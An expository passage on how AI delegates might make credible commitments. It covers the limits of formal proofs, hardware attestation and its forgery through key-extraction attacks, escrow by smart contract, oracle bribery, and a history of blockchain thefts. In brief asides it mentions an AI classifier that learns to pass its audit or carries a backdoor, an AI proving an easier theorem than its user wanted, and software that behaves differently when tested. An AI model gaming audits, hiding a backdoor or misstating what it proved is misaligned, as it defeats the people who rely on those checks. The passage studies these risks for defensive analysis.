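A proof that a program produced an output covers one finished computation, whereas a promise that an agent will not attack covers every future situation and every means of action its owner has. Song states explicitly that the proof shows that the provider possesses a computation that follows the rules, but not which machine performed it. The first farmer could prove that every payment was within the limit and still steal the neighbour's tractor or use an undisclosed helper. Ruling this out would require a complete list of the programs and machines the farmer controls, with a proof about each.

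AI-written proofs make it easier to prove things about the programs on the list. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using Anthropic's model to formalise the main theorems behind VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to existing proof systems. The underlying paper contained thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments, and the work gave strong evidence that the paper's theorems follow from the stated assumptions. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a formal proof, because a small checker verifies each step. If AI can do in days what took the seL4 team years, many more delegates could come with proofs about their software.

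The remaining errors are likely to be in whatever the proof leaves out. For example, FlashProve's protocol has a machine-checked proof of soundness, but its developers only tested the programs that implement it. An AI might also prove an easier theorem than its user wanted, so somebody still has to check whether the theorem's statement captures the promise.

Even a spending limit is hard to specify fully. A delegate that never pays out more than €500 could still sign a lease that costs €10,000 next year, or sell the farm's tractor for €1. The farmers could add rules about debts and sales, but these would cover only the cases they thought of. Gabbay calls the difference between the formal rule and what people actually want the "specification gap", and argues that mathematics and cryptography cannot close it by themselves.

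"Harm" is much harder to specify than "spend". A program can total its own payments, but harm happens to other people, and whether an action caused it depends on what would have happened otherwise. A rule against leaving anybody worse off would forbid outbidding a rival for a plot of land, while a rule against physical damage would permit emptying the rival's bank account. A rule could instead forbid anything the affected people would reasonably object to, but nobody has managed to write that judgement as a formula.

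The parties could let an AI classifier chosen in advance judge each action, as in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, and require a proof of its verdict. The proof would show only that this classifier labelled the action harmless. The classifier could be wrong, could have learned to pass its audit, or could contain a backdoor that makes it approve an attack.

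## Hardware attestation and who must be trusted

Special hardware can provide evidence of what a program did with less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. A trusted execution environment is an area of a chip meant to run code that the machine's owner can neither read nor alter. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that it separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. Intel and AMD build these environments into their server processors, and NVIDIA has a version for the graphics processors that run AI models. Nearly half of the blocks on the Ethereum blockchain already come from systems that use this technology, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026).

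### How attestation works

Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which code it is running. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the process for AMD's server chips, and other makers' versions follow the same pattern. Suppose player B's delegate runs on B's own server, and player A wants to know what program the delegate is.

1. While the server loads the delegate, a separate security processor on the chip computes a hash of the first page of memory. It hashes that result together with the second page, and so on to the end. The final value is the measurement. Changing one byte, or loading the pages in a different order, produces a different measurement.
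2. A sends the delegate a random number. The security processor puts this number and the measurement into a short report and signs it. The number proves that B isn't replaying an old report. The signing key comes from secrets that AMD fuses into the chip during manufacture, combined with the version of the chip's internal software (its firmware).
3. AMD publishes a certificate for that chip's key. A second AMD key signs the certificate, and AMD's root key signs the certificate for the second key. A keeps a copy of the public half of the root key and checks each signature in turn.
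4. A compares the measurement with the expected value and rejects the report if the firmware is a version with known flaws.

A calculates the expected measurement by compiling the delegate's source code. This works only if compiling always yields the same bytes, and even a timestamp in the program can change them. The delegate can also put the hash of an encryption key into the report, which assures A that only the measured program can read messages encrypted with that key.

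Program equilibrium depends on each side running the code that the other side reads, and attestation provides evidence that it does. Two delegates could carry out CliqueBot's test by cooperating only with a counterpart whose measurement matches their own. They could also read each other's source code, as FairBot does, and use attestation to confirm that the other server is running it.

But Asad and colleagues stress that the measurement is "an identity, not a behavioural assertion", so a program with a backdoor still has a valid measurement. The measurement also covers only what the server loads at launch. If the delegate then fetches a neural network from disk, A learns nothing about the network unless the measured code checks the network's hash first. B can switch the server off at any time, including just before the delegate is due to pay. Attestation also doesn't cover B's other machines,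 which could be running an undisclosed helper.

### Forged attestations

Asad and colleagues write that the design replaces trust in many parties with trust in AMD. A must also trust whoever physically holds the machine, which in this example is B. In autumn 2025, two teams with overlapping members showed that such a person needs little to cheat.

SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted the attestation key from an Intel server within 45 minutes. They had physical access to the machine and used second-hand electronics that cost less than $1,000. With the key, they could decrypt confidential smart contract data on two blockchain networks, Phala and Secret, and fake proofs of storage on a third, Crust.

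WireTap worked on an older type of memory. A month later, TEE.fail extended the attack to current servers, again with equipment costing under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *Poster: TEE.fail* that they took attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. They could then sign any report, and standard checks accepted the forgeries. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them run AI software without protection while appearing to protect it. On AMD's newest chips, they extracted a program's secret signing keys from inside the protected area. The weakness is in how the processors encrypt memory, and Intel told the researchers that a software update cannot fix it.

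With a stolen key, B can send A a report that contains CliqueBot's measurement while running a program that always defects, and A cannot detect the deviation. The equipment is a one-off expense of about $1,000. If each unit of payoff is worth $1, each betrayal gains B $2 (5 instead of 3), so B needs 500 victims to recover the cost. At $1,000 a unit, one betrayal gains $2,000, twice the cost. These sums ignore B's labour and the risk of getting caught, but they suggest that attestation from a machine in the owner's hands can support only promises with little money at stake.

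Both manufacturers say their products are not meant to prevent physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) said the research did not change this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no countermeasures. Schneier replied that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The companies' position is reasonable for a business that rents a cloud server and mainly fears hackers and other tenants. Schneier's objection is stronger between delegates, because the person with the most reason to cheat often owns the machine.

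Some attacks do not need physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's first chips of this type derive their attestation keys. An attacker with full control of the host computer could use this secret to forge reports for any firmware version. The attack applies to one generation of chips, which A could refuse to accept.

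### Approved machines and their gatekeepers

A forged report still identifies the chip whose key signed it, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that chip. A can therefore refuse reports from any chip that isn't in a guarded building. Chuang and colleagues say operators have begun doing this in two ways, by checking that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre and by accepting only individual chips on an approved list.

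*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, surveys how affected networks responded. Every network that published a response either already controlled who could operate a machine or began to. Secret, for instance, lets machines in Microsoft's cloud join without manual approval, while other machines must be added to a list or approved by a vote.

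Even an honest farmer with a server in the barn can no longer make a credible commitment this way. The delegate must run in an approved company's building, and that company can refuse the farmer's business or switch the delegate off. In Schelling's terms, whoever keeps the list of approved companies now decides who has the power to make a promise. The chip maker also has a say in this, because no chip can produce a valid report without the maker's certificate.

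Some researchers accept this openly. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends that a neutral third party with no incentive to attack either side host the machine, and names cloud providers as natural candidates. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". They reason that a cloud company would lose more in reputation and future revenue by attacking its customers than it could gain. This is the argument from repeated play, and it fails here too if the prize is large enough. It also fails when the cloud company is a party to the bargain and so is not disinterested, as when a delegate negotiates with Amazon on a machine in Amazon's data centre.

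### Governments and the choice of operators

A government may be able to compel a company to cheat even if it would never do so on its own initiative. A US national security letter demands records from a company and forbids it to tell the customer. The Ritual essay reports that more than 11,000 were issued in 2023, and argues that a cloud operator under such an order could capture data entering or leaving the protected area.

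In a passage it labels speculative, the essay then suggests that a government might also obtain the root keys of processors, since chip makers probably keep them. With help from both companies, the government could defeat the protection completely. Other sources partly support the claim about chip makers. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) states that the manufacturer knows either the attestation key or the secret behind it, and Asad and colleagues note that AMD stores the seeds of an optional type of key that it issues for cloud providers. But the essay gives no example of a government obtaining such keys, and a demand for records might not legally extend to them.

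Running the delegate with several operators in different countries helps with integrity (whether the program ran correctly) but harms secrecy. Suppose each operator has a 10% chance of being corrupt or under government orders, independently of the others. With five operators, a false result goes unnoticed only if all five are compromised, since one honest operator would produce a different answer. The chance of that is 1 in 100,000. But all five also hold the delegate's secrets, and the chance that at least one of them is compromised is 41%, compared with 10% for a single operator.

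Secure multi-party computation can reduce the conflict. The operators compute on fragments of the secret, and none of them ever holds the whole. This adds network traffic and slows results, especially over long distances. It is also hard to find independent operators, because five cloud companies may all use processors from one manufacturer.

Secrecy is often the reason delegates use the hardware. For example, running DiGiovanni and Clifton's sealed box in several countries would make the result more trustworthy, but it would also put the agents' secrets at greater risk.

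### Proposed repairs in 2026

The Ritual engineer complained that nobody could distinguish an Intel-based server in Google's cloud from one in a basement running the same published firmware. Google has since begun offering a check based on each chip's identifier, according to *Flashbots attestation verification now supports Google Cloud 'provenance checks'*. A second organisation can also vouch for a cloud company's systems. DigiCert (2026), which issues digital certificates, announced in June that it would do this for Google.

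Intel's scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, lets an owner or cloud company sign a statement that a particular chip belongs to a named owner. It is at an early stage. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney published a draft specification, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, in July 2026. The first release of Intel's software for the scheme only extracts the chips' identifiers, according to Benny_Intel's post on Intel's forum, *Platform Ownership Endorsements*. Sakurai's TEE Anchor uses the same idea but also covers AMD and Arm chips. It lets any organisation issue and revoke its own endorsements, and in tests on Intel machines the check added about 5 milliseconds. A could insist on endorsements from several organisations, and B would then have to deceive or corrupt each of them.

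An endorsement shows who owns a chip but not where it is now. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap* that a dishonest operator could move an endorsed machine out of the building, and it would keep passing the check until the endorsement expired or the operator updated its records. In Intel's draft, endorsements last five years by default, though Bronk and colleagues advise shorter periods. The earlier design by Rezabek and colleagues ties each attestation to a second security chip that the data centre has certified, and uses response times to detect messages relayed over a long distance. This design still depends on the operator to guard the building. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a joint registry of chips and their locations. Its members can inspect a machine in person, and a majority must approve each new entry, but visiting every chip is impractical at scale.

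Open hardware is meant to reduce how much users must trust the manufacturer. *About the Trustless TEEs category*, a notice on the Flashbots research forum, states that no trusted execution environment on the market can assure users that its hardware contains no hidden sabotage. Small security components have seen some progress. In May, GlobalPlatform (2026) launched Pavona, a set of open-source chip designs that includes two roots of trust, one of them designed for TSMC's advanced 3-nanometre process. In August, OpenTitan (2026) announced a design for wearables and other small devices. Neither includes a processor that could run a large AI model.

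A published design also does not prove that the factory followed it. *Trustless TEE update. August 24* objected that many supposedly open projects release only design code, which nobody can compare with the finished chip, and called for them to release the layout files too. Researchers are developing ways to image a chip without destroying it, and keys derived from tiny random variations in the silicon, so that no manufacturer needs to hold a copy. The Ritual engineer expects complete processors of this kind to take years.

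Rivals could also inspect each other's chips. The nearest existing example is a cooperative review described in Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*. Google's engineers spent five months in 2025 working with Intel's staff to look for vulnerabilities in the code behind Intel's trusted execution environment, but they did not examine the chips themselves. Because a single altered chip is enough for a betrayal, rivals would have to inspect the exact chip that will run the delegate and then guard it for as long as it is in use.

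### When neither side trusts the other's chip maker

Suppose two hostile countries each trust only processors made at home. If the program and its inputs are public, they do not need attestation. Each country can run the program on its own machines and compare answers with the other. If the answers differ, anyone else can repeat the calculation to see who is wrong.

Secret inputs are harder to handle, because putting a secret into the other side's chip may reveal it to them. A machine that contained one processor from each country, and accepted a result only when both agreed, would protect the result but not the secrets, since either processor could leak them. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem because each country uses its own hardware both to hold its secrets and to check the other's proofs. Multi-party computation can combine secrets from both sides in a similar way. Both methods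 are slower than a trusted chip, and neither reveals what the other country's remaining machines are doing.

The countries might instead agree on a chip maker and a data centre in a third country. This would restore the speed of ordinary attestation, but both would depend on a third party that either of them might bribe, threaten or invade. The host country would not need the power to punish a broken promise, but it would have to be strong enough to keep both countries out of the data centre.

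## Escrow and smart contracts

Locked assets can make a promise credible even if nobody inspects the program that made it. Two delegates can each put money beyond their own control, under rules that take it from whichever one breaks the agreement. Each then has a reason to perform, regardless of the other's code or chips. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, developed this idea in the 1990s and called it the smart contract. His simplest example was a vending machine, which exchanges goods for coins and is safe as long as breaking it open costs more than the coins inside are worth. He also imagined an electronic lock for a car bought on credit, which would give the bank control if the owner stopped paying. The lock would need exceptions, such as not disabling the car while it is traveling at 75 miles an hour.

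### Hostages that neither side holds

Economists call an asset pledged in this way a hostage. Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) distinguished commitments that support exchange from threats, which belong to conflict and rivalry. According to Masten's *Adaptation, adjudication, and private ordering* (2021), Williamson rejected the usual assumption that courts work well. Judges rarely know enough detail to work out what the parties would have wanted, so businesses often prefer their own safeguards. In one of Williamson's examples, suppliers who share a brand each post a bond that they lose if they lower quality. Somebody still has to inspect the goods, so the suppliers also set up an agency to monitor quality.

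A hostage given to secure a contract can give its holder a reason to break that contract. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman considers a buyer who orders 100 bushels of rice at $10 each for delivery in a month. The seller gains $200 by breaking the contract if somebody else offers $12 a bushel, and the buyer gains $200 by refusing delivery if somebody else offers rice at $8. If the buyer gives the seller a $250 deposit, the buyer has a reason to accept the rice, but the seller can keep the deposit and gain $450 by selling elsewhere. A deposit paid by the seller to the buyer has the same flaw. Friedman's solution is a hostage, such as the buyer's eldest son, that is precious to the giver and useless to the holder.

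The holder may also be unwilling to carry out the threat. In twelfth-century England, John Marshal gave his son William to King Stephen as a hostage to guarantee that he would surrender a castle. John broke his word, but Stephen could not bring himself to kill the boy.

A smart contract avoids both problems, because neither party holds the deposit and the program confiscates it even if nobody gains from the punishment. It does not prevent Stephen's other mistake, which was to overestimate how much John valued his son. John replied that he still had the "hammer and anvil" to make more sons. A deposit is a similarly poor guarantee if it is in a digital token that its owner can create at will or that has lost most of its value.

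### How a blockchain carries out a contract

To use a smart contract, a delegate sends the network a signed instruction called a transaction. The network's computers agree on the order of transactions, and each runs the contract's code on the same inputs. The code always gives the same result for the same inputs, so the computers can reject any record with different balances. Assets in the contract's account move only as its code allows, whatever their former owners want. The code runs only when somebody sends it a transaction, and the sender pays a fee for each step of the computation.

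Escrow by smart contract relies on a network that records only the transfers the contract allows, instead of a court that can seize assets. It works only if enough of the network's computers follow the rules and the code has no bug that a thief can exploit.

### How large the deposit must be

Suppose both players in the running example deposit an amount d, which the contract takes from anyone who defects. The deposit has the same effect on payoffs as the court's fine, so once d exceeds T − R = 2, cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does. But the contract already holds the money, so nobody has to find the defector and make them pay. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, derives the same condition for a game in which only one player can betray the other.

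As with the fine, d must be larger if the contract misses some breaches. If the contract recognises a breach with probability p, d must exceed 2/p. If the prize for a successful betrayal is 1,000 instead of 5, d must exceed 997 even when the contract recognises every breach, although joint cooperation is worth only 2 more to each player than joint defection. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) similarly warn in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that monitoring and penalties fall short when a few outcomes carry enormous payoffs.

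Large deposits also require a more accurate judge. If the contract wrongly takes an honest player's deposit with probability f, that player loses fd on average. With a deposit of 998, this loss exceeds the gain of 2 from cooperating once f is above about 0.2%. Raub notes that the simple model implies people would willingly pledge very valuable hostages, which they seldom do. For instance, employment contracts that make staff repay training costs if they leave early usually cover only part of those costs. The risk of losing the hostage through bad luck or a mistake probably explains some of this reluctance.

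### A swap that needs no judge

An atomic swap is an exchange in which both transfers happen or neither does. If both assets are on one blockchain, a single transaction can contain both transfers, and the network cancels the whole transaction if either fails. Two blockchains need a longer procedure. Suppose A has coins on blockchain 1 and wants B's coins on blockchain 2:

1. A chooses a long random number, keeps it secret and publishes its hash.
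2. A locks its coins in a contract on blockchain 1. B can take them within 48 hours by supplying the number that matches the hash. After that, A can take them back.
3. B locks its coins on blockchain 2 under the same hash, but with a limit of 24 hours.
4. A collects B's coins by supplying the number, which makes the number public.
5. B copies the number from blockchain 2 and uses it to collect A's coins on blockchain 1.

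If A never reveals the number, both sides get their own coins back. B's contract has the shorter time limit because A could otherwise wait until the last moment, collect B's coins and reclaim its own before B could respond. As long as both sides act in time, the swap removes the two outcomes in which one player cooperates alone, leaving only joint cooperation, worth 3 each, and no trade, worth 1 each.

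No judge is necessary because the contracts depend only on whether a number has the right hash and whether a deadline has passed, and the computers on each blockchain can check both. But A can end up with both sets of coins if B's server fails for the 24 hours after A reveals the number. A can also watch prices during the wait and abandon the swap if B's coins have fallen in value.

### Goods delivered outside the blockchain

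Friedman's rice cannot be put into a smart contract. The buyer and seller can still use one to hold deposits larger than the $200 that either might gain from a better offer:

1. The buyer locks the $1,000 price and a $250 deposit. The seller locks $250.
2. The seller delivers the rice, and the buyer inspects it.
3. If the buyer confirms delivery, the contract pays the seller $1,250 and returns $250 to the buyer.
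4. If the rice never arrives or is mouldy, the contract should refund the buyer and take the seller's deposit.

The fourth step requires a judge, because a buyer who received no rice would send the contract the same message as one who received it and lied. The seller's denial would also look the same whether or not it was honest.

The parties can avoid needing a judge by locking all the money until both sign the same settlement. Once good rice arrives, the buyer gets $250 back only by confirming delivery. But the buyer could refuse to sign unless the seller gives up part of the price. If they never agree, the buyer loses $250 and the seller loses $1,250, so the seller is under more pressure to give in. The more stubborn side tends to win this kind of bargaining. Both sides also lose their deposits if an honest disagreement about quality drags on.

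### Who reports what happened

An oracle supplies a smart contract with information about events outside the blockchain. The contract executes its terms based on whatever data the oracle supplies. Sun and colleagues point out that even a perfectly credible commitment can fail if its inputs are inaccurate. The parties could appoint a single arbitrator, but either side could bribe that person.

Another approach is to use several reporters who each risk their own money. *Verifiable Off-Chain Governance* (Hartnell and Battaglia, 2024) describes a design in which these reporters are operators who run the same software outside the blockchain. The contract accepts a result if, for example, three of five operators agree on it by the deadline. It pays them and takes part of the deposit of any operator who submitted something else. If each of five operators independently has a 10% chance of being wrong,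 at least three are wrong less than 0.9% of the time. This is a large improvement, but still over four times the error rate that an honest player with a deposit of 998 could tolerate.

Deposits deter a lone liar better than a conspiracy. If three of the five reporters agree to lie, the contract rewards them and penalises the two honest ones. Hartnell and Battaglia defend against this by keeping the inputs and code public, so that anyone can repeat the calculation and object. This works for checking how the votes were added up, but not for checking the reports themselves, because nobody can repeat the inspection of last month's rice.

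Other systems let the holders of a digital token vote on disputes. They reward voters who side with the majority and penalise the rest, on the theory that people who cannot coordinate will expect each other to choose the truth. Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, has used one run by a project called UMA. Somebody proposes an answer and posts a bond, and if others dispute the answer, UMA token holders vote.

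In March 2025, Polymarket users had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The token holders voted yes, although the two countries did not sign a deal until 30 April. Critics blamed one large holder, who reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes through three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its own clarification of the question, but refused refunds because it did not consider this a market failure. A quarter of the votes is not a majority, so other holders must also have voted yes, and the reward for voting with the majority gives smaller holders a reason to follow a large one.

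Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described in 2015 how a bribe could exploit such votes at no cost. Suppose voters earn 1 for siding with the majority and 0 otherwise, and the rice did not arrive. The seller promises 1.1 to anyone who votes "delivered" and ends up in the minority. The payoffs are then:

| | Majority votes "delivered" | Majority votes "not delivered" |
|---|---|---|
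| Vote "delivered" | 1 | 1.1 |
| Vote "not delivered" | 0 | 1 |

Voting "delivered" pays more in both cases. If everyone votes that way, nobody is in the minority and the seller pays nothing. The seller could lock the promised money in a smart contract to make the offer believable. Voters might resist because they value honesty, or because a corrupt verdict would lower the price of their tokens. The second reason is weak if the voting token is worth less than the assets in dispute.

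### Contingencies that nobody wrote down

Even an honest oracle can report only on the conditions the contract specifies. A contract is incomplete if it does not specify what should happen in every situation that might arise, and people often leave gaps deliberately. Masten describes a 636-page lease of the Chicago Skyway, a toll road, that uses the word "reasonable" 91 times. Such words let a court decide later what the parties could not settle in advance.

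Even precise wording may not show what the parties want. In the 1980s, IBM forbade its dealers to resell computers to unauthorised shops. An investigation found that about 30% of its 2,200 dealers knowingly did so, yet IBM ended its contracts with only about 3% of the violators it documented. Masten suggests that a complete ban let IBM dismiss a dealer without arguing in court over how much reselling was too much. A smart contract with the same wording would have expelled hundreds of dealers that IBM chose to keep.

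Automatic enforcement can make an incomplete contract worse, because nobody can overlook a harmless breach. The parties could give somebody the power to override the code, but they would have to trust that person. They could also write the contract in ordinary language, let software carry out the parts it can, and leave appeals to a court.

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas et al., 2026) studies the value lost to such gaps when the contracting parties are AI agents. Suppose two farmers share a well, and their contract limits how much each may pump. The best limit is high in a wet year and low in a dry one, but the contract cannot distinguish them. If a low limit wastes 4 units of value in a wet year, a high one wastes 6 in a dry year, and both kinds of year are equally likely, the low limit does better but still loses 2 units on average.

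In the general version, ω is the state of the world and W\*(ω) is the highest total payoff the agents could reach in that state. W_M(ω) is the highest total that self-interested agents can reach in equilibrium under contract M. The average loss is

Δ(M) = E[W\*(ω) − W_M(ω)],

where E is the average over all states. Huang and colleagues prove that Δ(M) is above zero for every permitted contract, and cannot be brought below some fixed positive amount by a cleverer one. They assume that under every permitted contract, there are some possible states in which the best outcome is not an equilibrium. The theorem follows almost immediately from this assumption, so its importance depends on how often the assumption holds.

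It can fail if the contract covers every contingency or allows unlimited payments for the right outcome. The farmers, for example, both know whether the year is dry, and a well-designed contract might get them to report it truthfully. The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that parties who can foresee their possible payoffs can often use such reports to make up for being unable to describe events in advance.

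The experiments provide evidence that gaps matter in practice. Huang and colleagues had five language models play one-round social dilemmas in which each player chose whether to cooperate and how much effort to make. Contracts could depend on cooperation but not on effort. In one condition, the models negotiated an agreement that nobody enforced. In another, a coding agent turned the agreement into a program that did enforce it. The average efficiency scores for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where 100 is best, were:

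| Instruction to the model | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Enforced by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| Neither instruction | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| Maximise the group's total | 99.5 | 100 | 99.9 |

Enforcement helped the models with selfish instructions, but they mostly cooperated in the way the contract could check and made little effort, which it could not check. In a simpler version without hidden effort, the shortfall under enforced contracts was only 16 percentage points and was not statistically significant. This supports the claim that the contract's inability to check effort caused most of the loss. However, the theorem concerns unobserved states of the world, and hidden effort is an unobserved action.

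A second experiment came closer to the theorem. Groups of models fished from a shared pond that regrew at a known rate in one version and an unpredictable rate in the other. Agents told to maximise the group's catch did better in both versions, whatever the type of contract. When the rate was known, a good contract was possible, but the models set catch limits far too low. They renegotiated in only 12.2% of the rounds in which their enforced contract was inefficient. Groups with enforced contracts ended up with less than groups without any, while groups with unenforced agreements gained more.

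Huang and colleagues conclude that agents need to care about each other's welfare because contracts alone are not enough. But they warn that a single selfish agent can exploit the others. An owner choosing a delegate therefore faces another Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a selfish delegate does better against a caring one. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could read each other's source code to check for this concern, which would bring back the problems of deception described earlier.

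### The cost of a deposit and who can pay it

Money in escrow cannot earn a return elsewhere. At an interest rate of 5% a year, locking up a deposit for a month costs about 0.42% of its value. The gain of 2 from cooperating covers that cost only if the deposit is below 480, which is too little for a one-month trade that needs a deposit of 997 to deter a betrayal worth 1,000. If the trade takes a day, the limit rises to about 14,600. Escrow is therefore much cheaper for fast digital exchanges than for harvests or building work. Some contracts reduce the cost by letting the deposit earn interest while it is locked.

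A delegate with many deals also needs a separate deposit for each one. If a rice seller used the same $250 to guarantee ten sales, the seller could gain $2,000 by breaking all ten contracts at once and lose only $250.

Agents without money can ask their owners to post deposits for them, but the owners must then trust the agents not to lose the money. The agents can also trade in small instalments. A buyer who splits an order into ten deliveries of ten bushels, and pays for each just before it is sent, never has more than $100 at risk. The seller can still abandon the remaining deliveries if somebody offers a better price.

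A party can also pledge something other than money. Raub's example is an employee who buys a house near a new job, which makes leaving costly and reassures the employer. An AI agent could similarly put its reputation at risk. Friedman (2000), in *Contracts in Cyberspace*, names reputation as the main form of private contract enforcement. But a new agent has no reputation to lose, and an old one may be able to start again under another name.

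Raub adds that a deposit can show which partners are reliable, because those who do not intend to cheat expect to get it back. This puts honest agents without money at a disadvantage, since a stranger cannot tell whether an agent posted no deposit because it is poor or because it intends to cheat.

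## The record of smart contract and bridge exploits

Escrow works only if nobody can take the deposit before the contract decides who gets it. Thieves have been testing this for a decade, and because blockchains are public, their successes are easy to document. Beyer (2026), in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, counts 218 thefts from contracts and cryptocurrency companies between January 2022 and March 2026, with losses of $7.76 billion. These thefts have five main causes:

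| Cause | Example | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | An arithmetic error at Cetus, an exchange run by contracts, in 2025 | $223 million |
| Code that worked as written but not as meant | A borrower from the lending contract Euler gave away its own collateral in 2023, then collected the discount for taking over bad loans | $197 million |
| False input | A forged message to KelpDAO's bridge in 2026 | $292 million |
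| Stolen keys | Thieves obtained five of the nine keys to the Ronin bridge in 2022 | $624 million |
| Captured governance | A thief borrowed enough votes at Beanstalk in 2022 to pass a proposal that paid out its funds | $181 million |

A bridge locks assets on one blockchain and issues claims to them on another. A key is the secret number that a person or program needs to sign transactions.

Distinguishing the first two causes requires knowing what a contract's developers intended, which the computers running it cannot determine. This became a practical problem in the first large theft.

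### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund run by a contract on Ethereum. It raised about $150 million in the spring of 2016. Members voted on which projects to fund, and anyone who wanted to leave could move their share of the money to a new fund. The contract handled a departure in three steps:

1. Move the member's share to the new fund.
2. Pay the member any rewards due.
3. Set the member's balance to zero.

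On Ethereum, paying a contract also runs that contract's code. On 17 June 2016, an attacker used a contract that responded to a payment from The DAO by submitting another request to leave. The DAO had not yet set the attacker's balance to zero, so it moved the same share again. A member with 10 coins who repeated this 30 times would take 300. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million. Setting the balance to zero before making any payment would have prevented the theft.

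Programmers call this flaw reentrancy. It is now well known and makes up only 2.1% of the problems auditors report, but Beyer still attributes 14 thefts and $256 million in losses since 2022 to it.

The DAO's published terms gave the code priority over any description of it. Someone claiming to be the attacker relied on these terms in an open letter, calling the ether a legitimate reward for using a feature of the program. Hobbes's question of fact was easy to answer because everyone could see the transfers. The question of right was whether the attacker had broken a rule, and the contract could not settle that because its code had allowed every step. Most Ethereum users settled it by adopting a changed ledger that returned the money.

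### From nine signers to one, and then to 150

Ronin's bridge served players of an online game. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that approve transactions. Sky Mavis, the game's developer, ran four of the validators. A fifth had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period in 2021, and nobody had cancelled the permission. Thieves who broke into Sky Mavis could therefore obtain all five signatures. They took $624 million in March 2022, and the company noticed only six days later, when a user could not withdraw money.

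KelpDAO issues a token called rsETH, which represents ether that earns a return. A contract on Ethereum held rsETH in escrow while people used matching tokens on other blockchains, and released it when somebody gave up the matching tokens. A contract on Ethereum can't read another blockchain, so this one relied on signed messages from a single verifier. LayerZero, the company that ran the verifier, describes the attack as follows:

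1. On 6 March 2026, the attackers tricked a LayerZero developer and stole credentials that let them into its cloud systems.
2. They altered two of the servers that told the verifier what was happening on other blockchains. These servers then sent false data to the verifier and correct data to LayerZero's monitoring tools.
3. On 18 April, they flooded an outside data provider with traffic, which left the verifier dependent on the two altered servers.
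4. The verifier signed a message about tokens that nobody had given up, and the contract released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

The thieves took 74% of the escrow, according to Hypernative's *The KelpDAO Observation-Layer Exploit* (2026). Runtime Verification, which sells mathematical checks of software, points out that the escrow contract worked as its designers intended. A proof that its code was correct would not have stopped the theft. The altered servers played the same role as the rigged warehouse scale in an earlier example, and they passed inspection, as a program can when it detects that it is being tested.

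LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the next day, blamed KelpDAO for relying on one verifier. Three weeks later, the company conceded that it should not have let its verifier act alone for high-value transfers, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026). LayerZero now refuses to be the only required verifier. A second verifier would have helped only if it got its data from a different source.

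Chainflip, a service that swaps coins between blockchains, already had far more signers. Each of its 150 validators held part of a key, and 100 of them had to take part in each signature, according to Molly White, who keeps a record of the cryptocurrency industry's failures. If each validator had an independent 10% chance of being compromised, a thief would have less than a 1 in 10⁶¹ chance of controlling 100. On 21 November 2026, a thief used valid signatures to take about $12.6 million, nearly everything in two of Chainflip's vaults.

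Two days later, Chainflip published a probable cause in its *Incident Report* (2026), which says the thief registered as a candidate validator by depositing the minimum stake. Existing validators accept connections from candidates, and the thief apparently used those connections to exploit a flaw in a networking library, run code on the validators' machines and copy their parts of the key. Chainflip is still investigating and has not confirmed every step.

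If this account is right, the calculation above fails because the validators all ran the same software. If there was, say, a 1% chance that the library contained such a flaw, the thief's chance of success would have been about 1%, whether Chainflip had 15 validators or 150.

The response was also slow. Eight minutes after the first theft, an automated monitor posted a warning, but Chainflip had not connected the monitor to an alarm because it had given false warnings before. The thief emptied the second vault 22 minutes later. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* adds that the thief took another 10.48 bitcoin about three hours after the validators had switched to new keys, because the old key still worked for those coins.

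THORChain, a similar service, had suffered a related theft in May. One of its more than 100 validators took roughly $10.7 million, according to Peterson (2026). THORChain found that the attacker had combined three minor flaws in its signing process.

### What the totals count

Published totals differ because each organisation has its own rules about what to include:

| Counted by | Period | Losses | Incidents | Coverage |
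|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | 2025, to early December | $3.41 billion | not given | Includes exchanges and $713 million from personal wallets |
| SlowMist | 2025 | $2.94 billion | 200 | Thefts across the industry |
| Blockaid | First half of 2026 | About $1.1 billion | 212 | Incidents the firm verified |
| Immunefi | First half of 2026 | $972 million | 207 | Losses by cryptocurrency projects |
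| QuillAudits | First half of 2026 | $935 million | 87 | Financial services run by contracts |
| Global Ledger | First half of 2026 | $1.32 billion | 224 | Includes about $282 million from one personal wallet |

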